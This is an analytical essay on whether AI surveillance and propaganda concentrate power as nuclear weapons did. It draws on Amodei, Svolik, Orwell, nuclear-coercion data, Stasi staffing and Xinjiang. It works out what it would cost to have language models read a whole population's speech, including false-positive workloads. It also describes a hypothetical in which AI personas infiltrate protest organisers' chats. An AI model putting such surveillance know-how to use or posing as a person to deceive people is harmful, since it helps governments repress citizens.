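# Whether AI surveillance and propaganda concentrate power as nuclear weapons did

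## The argument and its premises

Mass surveillance means collecting and examining the communications, movements or faces of a whole population, not only named suspects. Automated propaganda means political persuasion, distraction or censorship that AI systems produce, target or carry out with little human labour. Some writers argue that the two together, using the existing internet, could give rulers control over their populations as consequential as the atomic bomb.

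The argument compares AI surveillance and propaganda with nuclear weapons in how they concentrate power, not in how much they destroy. Power becomes concentrated when fewer people can decide more, with fewer others able to stop them. George Orwell feared in 1945 that the bomb would have this effect. The argument about AI is that a government able to read what everyone writes and adjust what everyone sees would gain a similar advantage over its own citizens, perhaps without killing many of them. Some versions of the comparison are looser. Links' *The silent bomb*, a socialist opinion piece from 2026, warns that unchecked competition between companies and great powers could turn AI into a weapon of mass destruction that damages the human mind.

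### The ruler's two problems

Every ruler has to control both the population and the police, soldiers, censors and party officials who keep it under control. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), builds his theory of dictatorship on a similar pair of problems. He calls the threat from the excluded majority the problem of authoritarian control, and the threat from the dictator's own allies the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Dictators need these allies because they rarely have enough resources to govern alone, and the allies often include the generals in charge of repression.

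Nicolae Ceauşescu's government in Romania had both problems at once in December 1989. After riots in Timişoara, it called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on Ceauşescu. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. The protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days soldiers had arrested Ceauşescu, and they executed him after a summary military trial.

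Crowds of that kind bring down fewer dictators than regime insiders do. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and established how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count excludes leaders who died naturally or left office constitutionally, for example through an election or a ruling body's vote.

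In the eighteenth century, David Hume explained in *Of the First Principles of Government* why rulers are so vulnerable to their own supporters. He reasoned that force is always with the governed, so a government can rest only on opinion, meaning people's belief that it serves their interests or has a right to rule. This holds for despots too. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A tyrant cannot rule by fear alone, because his own bodily strength reaches only a short distance and he needs people who obey him for some other reason to frighten the public.

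Solving both problems has therefore required many willing people. People have to read the letters, follow the suspects and stand in front of the crowd, and any of them can refuse, leak or change sides. Political scientists call it elite defection when officials, officers or party members refuse to keep serving a ruler.

The internet has already made part of this work easier. People leave records of what they say in posts and messages, of where they go in phone location data, and of whom they know in contact lists and group chats. In the United States, according to *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, data brokers sell professional, financial, educational and family histories, while government agencies harvest or buy location data, tax records and addresses. The journalist James Ball (2026) writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that one login to a delivery service through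 X, or a TikTok account linked to a shop for a discount, is enough to put a name to an anonymous account, and that an agency can then work out the person's contacts. Companies gathered most of this material for commercial reasons, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) warns that such data never stays within an innocent purpose and soon becomes "a tempting weapon" for those who want power over a society. The internet also gives whoever runs a feed, an inbox or a chatbot a private channel to each person, whose neighbours do not see what was sent.

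### Amodei's account

*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Dario Amodei published on 26 January 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the danger. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Most of what Amodei fears depends on systems that did not exist when he wrote. Present tools are the recognition, prediction and language systems that governments can buy or run today. Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work and can act for long periods on its own. Amodei defines "powerful AI" more strictly, as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own at tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions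 of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January he thought it could be only one to two years away, though possibly much further.

A government in command of such a "country" would have four tools that worry him:

- Fully autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones, under the coordination of powerful AI, could defeat any army and could also follow every citizen around.
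- Surveillance. Powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It could draw up a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so.
- Propaganda. A personal AI agent that knew someone for years could use that knowledge to shape all of their opinions. Amodei takes the intense attachments that some people already form to chatbots as an early sign of this influence.
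- Strategic advice. A "virtual Bismarck" could plan diplomacy, war and economic policy, and could make better use of the weapons, the surveillance and the propaganda.

The list rests on Amodei's point that current autocracies can be only so repressive because they need humans to carry out their orders, and humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. An autocracy that relied on AI instead would not have those limits. He applies the same point to democracies, where his main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

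Amodei also ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, since China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with competitive AI come second. He wants them to have these tools for defence, but the tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get round the safeguards that stop armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own population. Non-democratic countries with large datacenters are third, because their governments could seize the machines even though they cannot build leading models. AI companies come last. He admits that this is awkward for him to say, but they have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and he thinks they could use their products to brainwash those users. The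 main things they lack are a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments respond, because he advises democracies to arm themselves with AI and his company sells it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Anthropic held a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and that Claude ran in classified networks through partners including Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software US immigration officers use to find migrants. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulation that would mainly hurt open models, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has also accused it of fearmongering. Amodei rejects the accusation. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a fight over contracts between Anthropic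 and the Trump administration, its largest potential customer, and predicts that the administration will have to give way because Claude is so deeply embedded in government systems.

### The five premises

Amodei does not claim that surveillance and propaganda match the bomb. That argument borrows from his and from several others, and in full it needs five premises:

1. Nuclear weapons concentrated power.
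2. AI removes the labour limit on surveillance, and surveillance keeps rulers in power.
3. Automated propaganda can shape what a population believes.
4. Together, surveillance and propaganda close the ways in which autocracies have ended.
5. Present tools and infrastructure suffice for this, without advanced AI.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 describe the control a ruler would gain. Premise 1 provides the standard of comparison. If it is false, that control might still be dangerous, but it would not resemble nuclear weapons. Premise 5 concerns timing. Without it, the argument is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

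Amodei says almost nothing about premise 1 and doesn't explain how nuclear weapons affected the distribution of power within or between states. He mentions them mainly as a deterrent that might fail against powerful AI, and in likening the sale of advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Premise 2 combines a claim about cost with a claim about politics. The labour limit is the number of people needed to go through what a state has collected. Ball, who worked on the Guardian's reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency, recalls that the agency aimed to "collect it all" and gathered far more than it could analyse in real time. To justify a programme that had cost billions of dollars, it could show Congress only one intercepted donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. Amodei suggests that a government could record everything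 people say to each other on street corners. This would once have produced too much tape to manage, but AI could transcribe and interpret it and build a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He also accepts the political claim, because he expects such a government to find "pockets of disloyalty" and stamp them out before they grow. He makes these claims chiefly about powerful AI, though he notes that China has already used AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs.

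Amodei's claim about propaganda is stronger than premise 3 requires. He thinks that much more powerful models could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology, even under a level of repression that would normally provoke revolt. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* relies on a weaker effect that doesn't require such models. AI-made entertainment crowds out political information, and faked pictures and videos lead audiences to expect falsehood, so people may dismiss true reports against the regime when they do get through. If people stop believing anyone else, that may serve the rulers nearly as well as belief in the rulers themselves. Premise 3 covers both effects, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

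The most uncompromising advocate of premise 4 is the political philosopher Chris Bertram, in *Into the darkness?* (2026). Resistance requires people to find one another, argue and plan. Bertram reasons that if AI analyses all of that talk in real time, it can send the police to arrest the conspirators before they act. Even private acts of conscience, such as sheltering people in a basement, would become hard to hide, because the extra occupants would make the building's energy readings differ from its neighbours'. He fears "endless tyranny", though he grants that a few institutional obstacles remain for now and that ageing and death will still remove individual rulers. A truly endless tyranny would be existential-scale, meaning able to destroy humanity's long-term prospects through extinction or irreversible oppression.

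Amodei comes close to this. He expects populations without powerful AI of their own to find such regimes very difficult to overthrow, and he describes some uses of AI as attempts to take people's freedom permanently. He allows that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda alone. But he says his essay is not meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", and elsewhere in it his argument depends largely on drones, which replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Premise 4 leaves out the drones. In Bertram's account human officers still make the arrests, so surveillance and propaganda would have to keep those officers loyal as well as keeping the public quiet. They would also have to preserve the regime, not just its leader. Insiders replaced Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964, which Svolik's data record as the fall of a leader, but the Soviet system continued.

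Premise 5 is the furthest from Amodei's claims, since he says that powerful AI is the level that raises civilisational concerns for him. Ball defends it with a hypothetical scene in which federal agents arrive in an American city where residents are preparing to protest. In it, the FBI has spent months running AI personas that have been accepted into the organisers' Signal and Telegram groups, other systems match usernames to real identities, and face recognition identifies people when they cross a police line. Ball maintains that every component is already in wide use, so whether this happens is "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) likewise treats AI-enhanced mass surveillance as something societies can still choose not to implement.

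How much Ball and Amodei disagree depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within a year or two of January 2026, the early end of Amodei's range, a government that found present tools inadequate would not have to wait long for better ones. If it takes decades, whether the people now living under such governments have anything new to fear depends on premise 5.

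## How nuclear weapons concentrated power, and where they did not

Whether nuclear weapons concentrated power depends on who gained power over whom. Among states, they might have left fewer able to shape world affairs, or let those with the weapons give orders to everyone else. Within each state, they might have left fewer people able to decide on war, or made rulers safer from their own subjects, which is what people now fear from AI.

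### Fewer powerful states

Two months after the destruction of Hiroshima, Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that newspapers had hardly asked the question he thought mattered most, which was how difficult the bomb was to make. While the bomb was still a rumour, many people had believed that almost anybody would be able to build one once physicists split the atom. Orwell reasoned that a weapon that easy to make would have erased the difference between great and small states and greatly weakened the state's power over the individual. But President Truman's remarks suggested that the bomb was hugely expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to make it.

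Orwell thought that, with some exceptions, an age generally tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Almost any country could produce muskets, which helped the American and French revolutions to succeed. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could still make it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence. The number of serious military powers had fallen since then. He counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945, and thought there might eventually be two.

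Orwell expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years. Two or three "monstrous super-states" would then divide the world. Unable to conquer one another, they would tacitly agree never to use the bomb among themselves, and would use it, or threaten to, only against people who could not retaliate. The result would be a permanent "cold war" between states as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. Orwell took this division of the world from James Burnham, the American author of *The Managerial Revolution*, who had predicted a few great empires, each ruled by an oligarchy that chose its own members.

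Much of this came true. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, two superpowers dominated world politics for the next four decades, and no state has used nuclear weapons against another that had them. Orwell was less accurate about cost. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, including Pakistan and North Korea, which were never major industrial powers. Cost has helped keep the number low, but non-proliferation treaties may have too.

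Nuclear weapons still give nine governments a power over everyone else that no earlier weapon gave. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Van Buuren says the world's population lives under an oligarchy of nuclear states. A large nuclear war would disrupt the climate and cause famine in countries whose citizens had no vote on it. Even allies under another state's nuclear protection help pay for it and become possible targets, but the protector decides whether to fire. In this sense, nuclear weapons concentrated the power to destroy in a few states.

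### One decision-maker inside the state

A nuclear monarchy places the decision to use nuclear weapons in the hands of one leader or very few people. The name comes from Elaine Scarry, an American scholar who calls the arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that nothing in the US Constitution can justify it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney writes of "nuclear despotism". As van Buuren reconstructs the reasoning, it runs from the speed of missiles to the authority of one person:

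1. No state can reliably shoot down ballistic missiles, so governments rely on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack.
2. Only minutes may pass between the detection of a missile and its impact.
3. The first missiles might kill the country's leaders or cut their communications, so the order to retaliate has to go out before they land.
4. A parliament or a cabinet cannot meet and argue in that time, but one person can decide.
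5. War could begin on any day, so this emergency power never lapses.

Practice largely fits the theory. A 2010 study by Born, Gill and Hänggi found that the executive controls the decision to use nuclear weapons in every nuclear-armed state for which information is available. In France two military officials must verify the president's order, and in Israel two people must authorise a launch, but neither country gives legislators or judges a role in the decision.

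Van Buuren asks how much of this concentration of power comes from the weapons themselves and how much from the strategies governments chose. The test is whether citizens can control a decision at all, by electing and removing representatives, organising parties and pressure groups, or taking part directly.

Missile flight time matters only for retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to consult a group of legislators or judges. Missile speed therefore does not justify letting a president order a first strike alone.

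Retaliation doesn't always protect a country either, because it can't stop missiles already on their way, and a small country might have nothing left to save. According to a 1954 estimate, ten ten-megaton warheads would effectively destroy the United Kingdom, and about fifteen similar weapons would do the same to France. For such countries, a counterstrike is useful only as a threat made beforehand, and the threatened strike may not need to be fast. Submarines can survive an attack and fire weeks later. India plans for delayed retaliation, which would leave time to re-form a government.

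The person entitled to order a nuclear strike is much harder to protect than the missiles, and governments have prepared for that person's death. British submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's instructions, and France appears to have a secret deputy, known only as the *inconnu de province* (anonymous provincial). But these arrangements pass the decision to unelected people whose orders or identities the public does not know. Van Buuren sees a paradox in governments hurrying so that an elected leader can decide before dying, because the hurry excludes every other elected representative.

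On this account, governments choose the nuclear monarchy because they want to be as certain as possible that they could retaliate, and nobody can tell them how much certainty deterrence needs. Van Buuren explains nuclear deception and much nuclear secrecy in the same way. A leader who wants the weapons only as a deterrent cannot admit it without weakening the threat, so voters who share that preference cannot tell which candidates hold it. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to reach the public. A government could instead trust that the mere existence of its weapons will deter attack, which would allow wider consultation and more openness. Van Buuren concedes that a frightened public might find this hard to accept.

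Other limits would remain under any strategy. A conventional war needs soldiers, factory workers and a certain level of morale, so a population that refuses to take part can slow it or stop it. A nuclear launch takes minutes and needs only a handful of people, so for this one act a ruler depends far less on the willing helpers Hume described. A nuclear war could also destroy the courts and parliaments that might have held the ruler to account. Van Buuren adds that its victims would include people all over the world who had no vote, though this objection applies to any national policy with serious effects abroad.

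Nuclear weapons concentrate power to an extreme degree, but only over the decision to use them. Van Buuren does not claim that they make the rest of a democracy undemocratic. Congress still approved the American defence budget, which gave it some say over what the arsenal contained. Being able to order the destruction of another country within minutes does not help a president raise a tax, silence a newspaper or win an election.

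### Making other states obey

Orwell forecast that the super-states would threaten people unable to retaliate. This is a forecast about compellence, which means using threats to make another party do something or give something up. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish it. Thomas Schelling, the economist who drew the distinction, thought compellence was harder than deterrence, and most later scholars have agreed.

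The largest test is *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book on nuclear coercion by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. The chapter uses 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Some threats had several challengers or targets, so there are 242 challenger-target pairs. The data exclude demands between states already at war. A threat succeeded if the target complied before the challenger used force, so the ultimatum to Iraq over Kuwait counts as a failure even though the American-led coalition won the war in 1991.

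Sechser and Fuhrmann summarize their results as a 20% success rate for nuclear states and "more than 30 percent" for other states. In *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their book, Perkovich (2017) gives the second figure as 32%. He adds that states with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 33% for states without nuclear weapons.

Other writers report different percentages because they divide by different totals. Nina Tannenwald, who studies the taboo on nuclear use, gives one in *Roundtable XI-15* by Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2020). A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, gives another. Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger counted the same data again in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). Downes and Glaser made a new list of only threats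 to use nuclear weapons in *Compelling with the Bomb?*.

| Success rate | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Sechser and Fuhrmann) | 10 successes among about 50 pairs with a nuclear-armed challenger | How often nuclear states got their way, whether or not they mentioned the bomb |
| Just under 5% (Trager and colleagues) | The same 10 successes among all 210 threats | Very little, because states without nuclear weapons made most of the 210 threats |
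| 20% against 23% (Kroenig, Noel and Krieger) | 10 of 49 against 16 of 69 | Nuclear and non-nuclear challengers since 1945 |
| 53% (Strategic Studies Quarterly) | 10 of 19 | The share of reputed successes among the crises in the book's case studies |
| 30% (Downes and Glaser) | 3 of 10 | Actual nuclear threats aimed at changing something |

The figure of 10 out of 19 is a misreading. Sechser and Fuhrmann selected nine of the crises as clear failures of nuclear coercion and the other ten because many people regard them as successes. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Think Again* (2017), another chapter of the book, concludes that none of the ten gives "unequivocal evidence" that nuclear coercion works. The 20% comes from a different set of ten successes. That set includes the return of Haiti's elected president in 1994 and the withdrawal of Serbian artillery from around Sarajevo, neither of which required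 nuclear weapons. The Sarajevo withdrawal appears three times because the United States, Britain and France all made the threat.

The comparison between 20% and 32% also needs correcting, because the data begin in 1918 and the higher figure includes many threats from years when no state had the bomb. Among threats made since 1945, the gap shrinks from twelve percentage points to about three, which Kroenig, Noel and Krieger find is too small to distinguish from chance. The data support the finding that states with the bomb succeed at compellence no more often than states without it, but they do not establish that nuclear weapons make a state worse at it.

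Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that challengers usually want a town, a stretch of territory or the release of hostages, and a nuclear attack would either destroy what they want or do nothing to obtain it. An attack would also bring sanctions and isolation, and might drive other countries to build bombs of their own. The challenger has usually lived without the thing it demands, so the target doubts that it would accept these consequences to get it. Nuclear weapons did not help the United States free its embassy staff in Tehran between 1979 and 1981, or help South Africa make its neighbours act against the African National Congress. In 1982, Argentina would not leave the Falkland Islands without a fight, even though Britain had deployed nuclear forces to the South Atlantic. Perkovich reports that in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear states won concessions 35% of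 the time and other states 36%.

Kroenig thinks such comparisons miss the advantage of having more nuclear weapons than the opponent. He first studied 20 crises between nuclear states and, in a post for Duck of Minerva, called the link between superiority and success "strong and unambiguous". Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the dataset he used originally recorded the superior side as winning only 10 of the 20. Some of those wins were cases of deterrence, such as China's decision not to attack Taiwan in 1995 and 1996.

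His later argument with Noel and Krieger is better. They accept that compellent threats by nuclear and non-nuclear states have succeeded at about the same rate since 1945, but point out that nuclear states make them far more often. A nuclear state made one about once in 1,000 opportunities, and a non-nuclear state about once in 16,000. Nuclear states therefore succeeded roughly fourteen times as often per opportunity. Nuclear states made 49 such threats against states with fewer nuclear weapons or none, and never threatened a state that had more.

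It is hard to say how much of this is due to the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union made 24 of the 49 threats, and they would have had armies and quarrels all over the world without it. Most of the targets were weaker, which is unsurprising because 42 of them had no nuclear weapons and far more countries lack them than have them. It is fairer to compare only pairs of nuclear states, where one side usually has the larger arsenal. In those pairs, the stronger side made seven threats and the weaker side made none. Seven is a small number, but the result favours Kroenig. However, a state that avoids challenging a stronger nuclear power has also been successfully deterred.

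In the roundtable, Kyle Beardsley objects that states choose to acquire the bomb, so an equal success rate might hide a real benefit if the states that sought it had been unusually bad at coercion beforehand. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that China and North Korea seem to have wanted it because they feared nuclear blackmail, not because they planned to blackmail others.

Downes and Glaser fall between the two camps. They point out that only 6 of the roughly 50 pairs with a nuclear-armed challenger involved a nuclear threat, so the statistics are weak evidence about whether such threats work. In their own search, they found ten nuclear threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan after Hiroshima and over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969.

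Nuclear threats have had mixed results, and one explanation is the choices states make before a threat arrives. A target that expects a nuclear threat and cares little about the dispute gives way early. The remaining targets are determined, so the number of warheads on each side no longer predicts who will yield. In 1969, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, without effect. China returned to border talks after the Soviet Union began asking other governments how they would view a real strike.

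A target that did not expect a nuclear threat, by contrast, has to take the challenger's arsenal into account for the first time in the middle of the crisis, and a large nuclear advantage then helps the challenger. Japan did not know before Hiroshima that the bomb existed, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had expected to install his missiles in Cuba unnoticed. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026), keeps this theory.

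There are only ten cases, so reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and the classification of the Cuban missile crisis is open to dispute. Beardsley suggests that it could also count as a Soviet success, since the United States withdrew its own missiles from Turkey and gave assurances about Fidel Castro's government. On any of these readings, nuclear weapons have occasionally forced a concession in an extreme crisis but have not given their owners general control over other countries.

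### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test in August 1949. If the bomb could let one state dominate the world, this was the best opportunity. Some Americans expected a great deal from the monopoly. In their reply to the roundtable, Sechser and Fuhrmann quote Truman's adviser Bernard Baruch: "America can get what it wants if she insists on it."

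Truman later implied that he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 by telling the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko that he would drop the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that he never made the threat. Downes and Glaser list no American attempt to compel another state with nuclear threats between Japan's surrender in 1945 and the Cuban crisis in 1962. During that period the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

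Ruling the world would have required much more than the ability to destroy cities. A conqueror has to collect taxes, run courts and police the streets, and the United States was sending its soldiers home. The Soviet army was already in Poland and Germany, which Washington would have wanted it to leave. A nuclear attack could have killed a great many Soviet citizens without removing that army, and might have started a war across the rest of Europe.

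Even in Japan, the clearest success, the United States dropped the bomb on a country already losing a total war. It then governed Japan through an occupation army and Japan's own officials.

Restraint may also have been part of the reason. A crueller government might have kept destroying cities until other countries submitted, and a single case, a four-year monopoly held by a democracy, cannot show how far it would have got. It would have had to act quickly, because the Soviet Union was likely to have its own bomb soon, as Orwell saw within weeks of the war's end, and any country threatened by the only nuclear power had every reason to build one too.

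### Rulers and their own people

Orwell feared that the bomb might rob "the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt", but of the predictions in his essay, this one failed most plainly.

Britain and France acquired nuclear weapons while their empires were breaking up. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and gave up most of its African colonies over the next fifteen years. France tested its first in the Algerian desert in February 1960, during a war against Algerian rebels, and conceded Algeria's independence in 1962. Portugal never had a bomb, yet it held Angola and Mozambique until 1975. South Africa's white government built a small nuclear arsenal, dismantled it, and then lost the country's first election open to all races, in 1994.

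Orwell's general rule holds up better than his prediction. The rule depends on rulers being able to use their dominant weapon, and a government cannot drop a nuclear bomb on a rebellious district without destroying its own roads, factories, taxpayers and soldiers. Colonial wars were therefore still fought with rifles, mines and aircraft, and cheap weapons still gave insurgents a chance. When rulers did crush a revolt, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956, they relied on tanks, which Orwell also listed as tyrannical weapons. The bomb may have helped the Soviet Union indirectly, because the risk of war with a nuclear power gave Western governments a strong reason not to send the Hungarians military help.

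The Soviet collapse is the hardest case for the view that nuclear weapons keep a government in power. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, though the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads. That was partly his choice, and a harsher leader might have held on for longer. Harsher men tried in August 1991, when a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, detained Gorbachev and ordered tanks into Moscow. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, and the plotters needed a few thousand soldiers willing to attack them. The nuclear arsenal was no use for this. The troops did not storm the parliament, the coup collapsed within three days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union no longer existed.

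Controlling nuclear weapons does not make a leader safer from his own government or army. Khrushchev had the authority to start a nuclear war, but his colleagues still removed him in 1964. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and its army overthrew the prime minister the next year.

Nuclear weapons can protect a ruler from foreign armies. Perkovich, following Sechser and Fuhrmann, credits Pakistan's arsenal with deterring large Indian attacks on Pakistan's heartland, and North Korea's government has good reason to value its own arsenal as a deterrent. But foreign powers removed only a few of the dictators in Svolik's count, and nuclear weapons don't protect a ruler from the insiders, crowds and assassins who brought down the others.

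## How AI removes the labour limit on mass surveillance

Unlike nuclear weapons, surveillance might warn a ruler of a protest or a coup in time to stop it. To watch a whole population, a state has to complete four steps:

1. Collecting. The state obtains records of what people say, where they go and whom they meet.
2. Linking. It attaches the records to individuals, so that a phone number, a car and a face all lead to one name.
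3. Interpreting. Officials or machines work out what the records mean and which people deserve attention.
4. Acting. Officials question, detain or warn those people, or watch them more closely.

A shortage of labour at any step of surveillance holds up the rest. A state that records every call learns very little if it employs nobody to listen, and even if it understands every call, it still needs people to question or arrest suspects.

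### What the internet had already made cheap

Collecting data about people became easy well before today's language models existed. Companies and data brokers already held people's posts, contacts and locations. Calls and messages pass through a limited number of cables, exchanges and company servers, where an agency can copy them in bulk. Cameras became cheap enough for shops, councils and homeowners to buy.

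It also became easier to link records to a person. Shared logins can unmask an anonymous account, and most phones carry an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. Even without a name attached, a phone's location records show where it is at night and during working hours, which is often enough to identify the owner.

Interpreting messages remained expensive because it required human readers, and there were never enough of them. A computer could search millions of messages for a name and map who called whom, but it could not reliably tell a threat from a joke or follow a plan through forty messages full of nicknames. Ball gives the everyday example of London's cameras, which are everywhere, but nobody watches the footage, even when someone whose bicycle was stolen wants it checked.

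### How many people the Stasi needed

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, tried to overcome the labour limit on surveillance with a large staff. On 31 October 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for roughly every 180 inhabitants, according to *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader on the secret police from Germany's federal archives (Bundesarchiv). That probably made it the largest secret security service in the world relative to the country's population. The Soviet KGB had one employee for nearly 600 inhabitants.

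The Stasi also had about 189,000 informants in 1989, of whom 173,000 worked for its counter-intelligence units, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's records. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported the same total, or about one East German in 100, from a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs. The earlier estimate was 174,000. Staff and informants together totalled about 280,000, or roughly one for every 58 inhabitants.

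Some of the Stasi's staff and informants did not watch anyone. The staff included passport officers and the shop assistants on the housing estate where the party leaders lived. About 30,000 informants lent the Stasi a flat, a telephone or a letterbox for its secret contacts. Fewer than 4,000 informants had the job of infiltrating groups that the Stasi considered hostile.

Even this organisation was limited by the size of its staff. In the late 1980s it could listen to at most 4,000 telephone calls at once, in a country of more than 16 million people, and it had nowhere near enough staff to evaluate that many. The department that tapped domestic calls employed just over 1,000 people.

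Letters caused the same difficulty. Machines steamed them open and glued them shut, and the Leipzig office could process up to 1,000 in a shift. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one evaluator read about 800 items a day. The Bundesarchiv doubts that anyone could keep this up, because the letters varied in length and handwriting and the list of things to look for kept growing. The Stasi had too few people to run such machines at full capacity in every district and read the opened letters.

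The Stasi could not keep hiring indefinitely to relieve its labour shortage. Its full-time staff grew from about 16,000 in 1956, with the fastest growth between 1968 and 1982, but from 1983 the state's financial crisis allowed only slight growth.

### The price of reading everything

Language models have changed the cost of interpreting more than that of any other step. Suppose a government wanted to read everything that 80 million people say, which is roughly the population of Germany. Matthias Mehl and colleagues, who recorded American and Mexican students, estimated in 2007 that a person speaks about 16,000 words a day. The calculation is then:

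- 80 million people speaking 16,000 words each produce 1.28 trillion words a day.
- Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. English needs about four tokens for every three words, so the total is roughly 1.7 trillion tokens a day.
- In early 2026 Google charged $0.10 per million tokens of input for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. Reading everything would cost about $170,000 a day, or about $60 million a year.

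That is less than a dollar a year for each person. A human who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, so the same job would take nearly 11 million readers, one for every seven or eight inhabitants. Writing a daily 50-token note on every person would add only $1,600 a day, at the same model's output price of $0.40 per million tokens.

The $60 million covers only the reading. Most of those 16,000 words are spoken face to face, so the government would first need a working microphone near everyone, and there is no known market price for that.

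It would then have to turn the sound into text. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words take about 107 minutes to say. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a transcription model at $0.003 a minute. At that price, transcribing the country's speech would cost about $26 million a day, or more than $9 billion a year, which is about 150 times the cost of reading it. A government could reduce this cost by running free software on its own machines, but $60 million is still far too low for a system that listens to everyone. The $60 million figure is a better guide to the cost of reading emails, posts and messages, which are already text and contain far fewer words.

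The text would be easy to store, since a day's worth would take up about eight terabytes and fit on a single large hard disk. Keeping the audio as well would take far more space.

False positives, harmless people whom a prediction system marks as threats, would be the larger problem. If the cheap model wrongly marked one person in 1,000 each day, officers would have 80,000 harmless people to investigate. At two cases per officer per day, this would occupy 40,000 officers, and none of that work would catch a conspirator.

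A better model could reduce the number. Rereading those 80,000 people's words with a model that costs fifty times as much would add only about $8,500 a day. But the better model would still make mistakes, and the government would need to know what a real conspirator sounds like, which is hard to learn from a handful of past cases. A government that does not mind punishing harmless people can skip most of the checking.

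### Xinjiang

China's government had few such scruples in Xinjiang, the north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Its police data platform there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, is the best-documented attempt to apply all four steps to a whole population.

Much of the evidence comes from Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. Nobody on the project logged in or saw the central computers, so the evidence is much stronger on what officers had to do than on how the platform analysed its data.

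It collected data from cameras, some of them with face recognition, and from devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. It also drew on data from checkpoints, petrol stations and electricity meters. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that recorded the codes of people's phones without their knowledge. Officials gathered the rest by hand, on the street and in people's homes, including details such as the colour of a car and a person's height to the centimetre.

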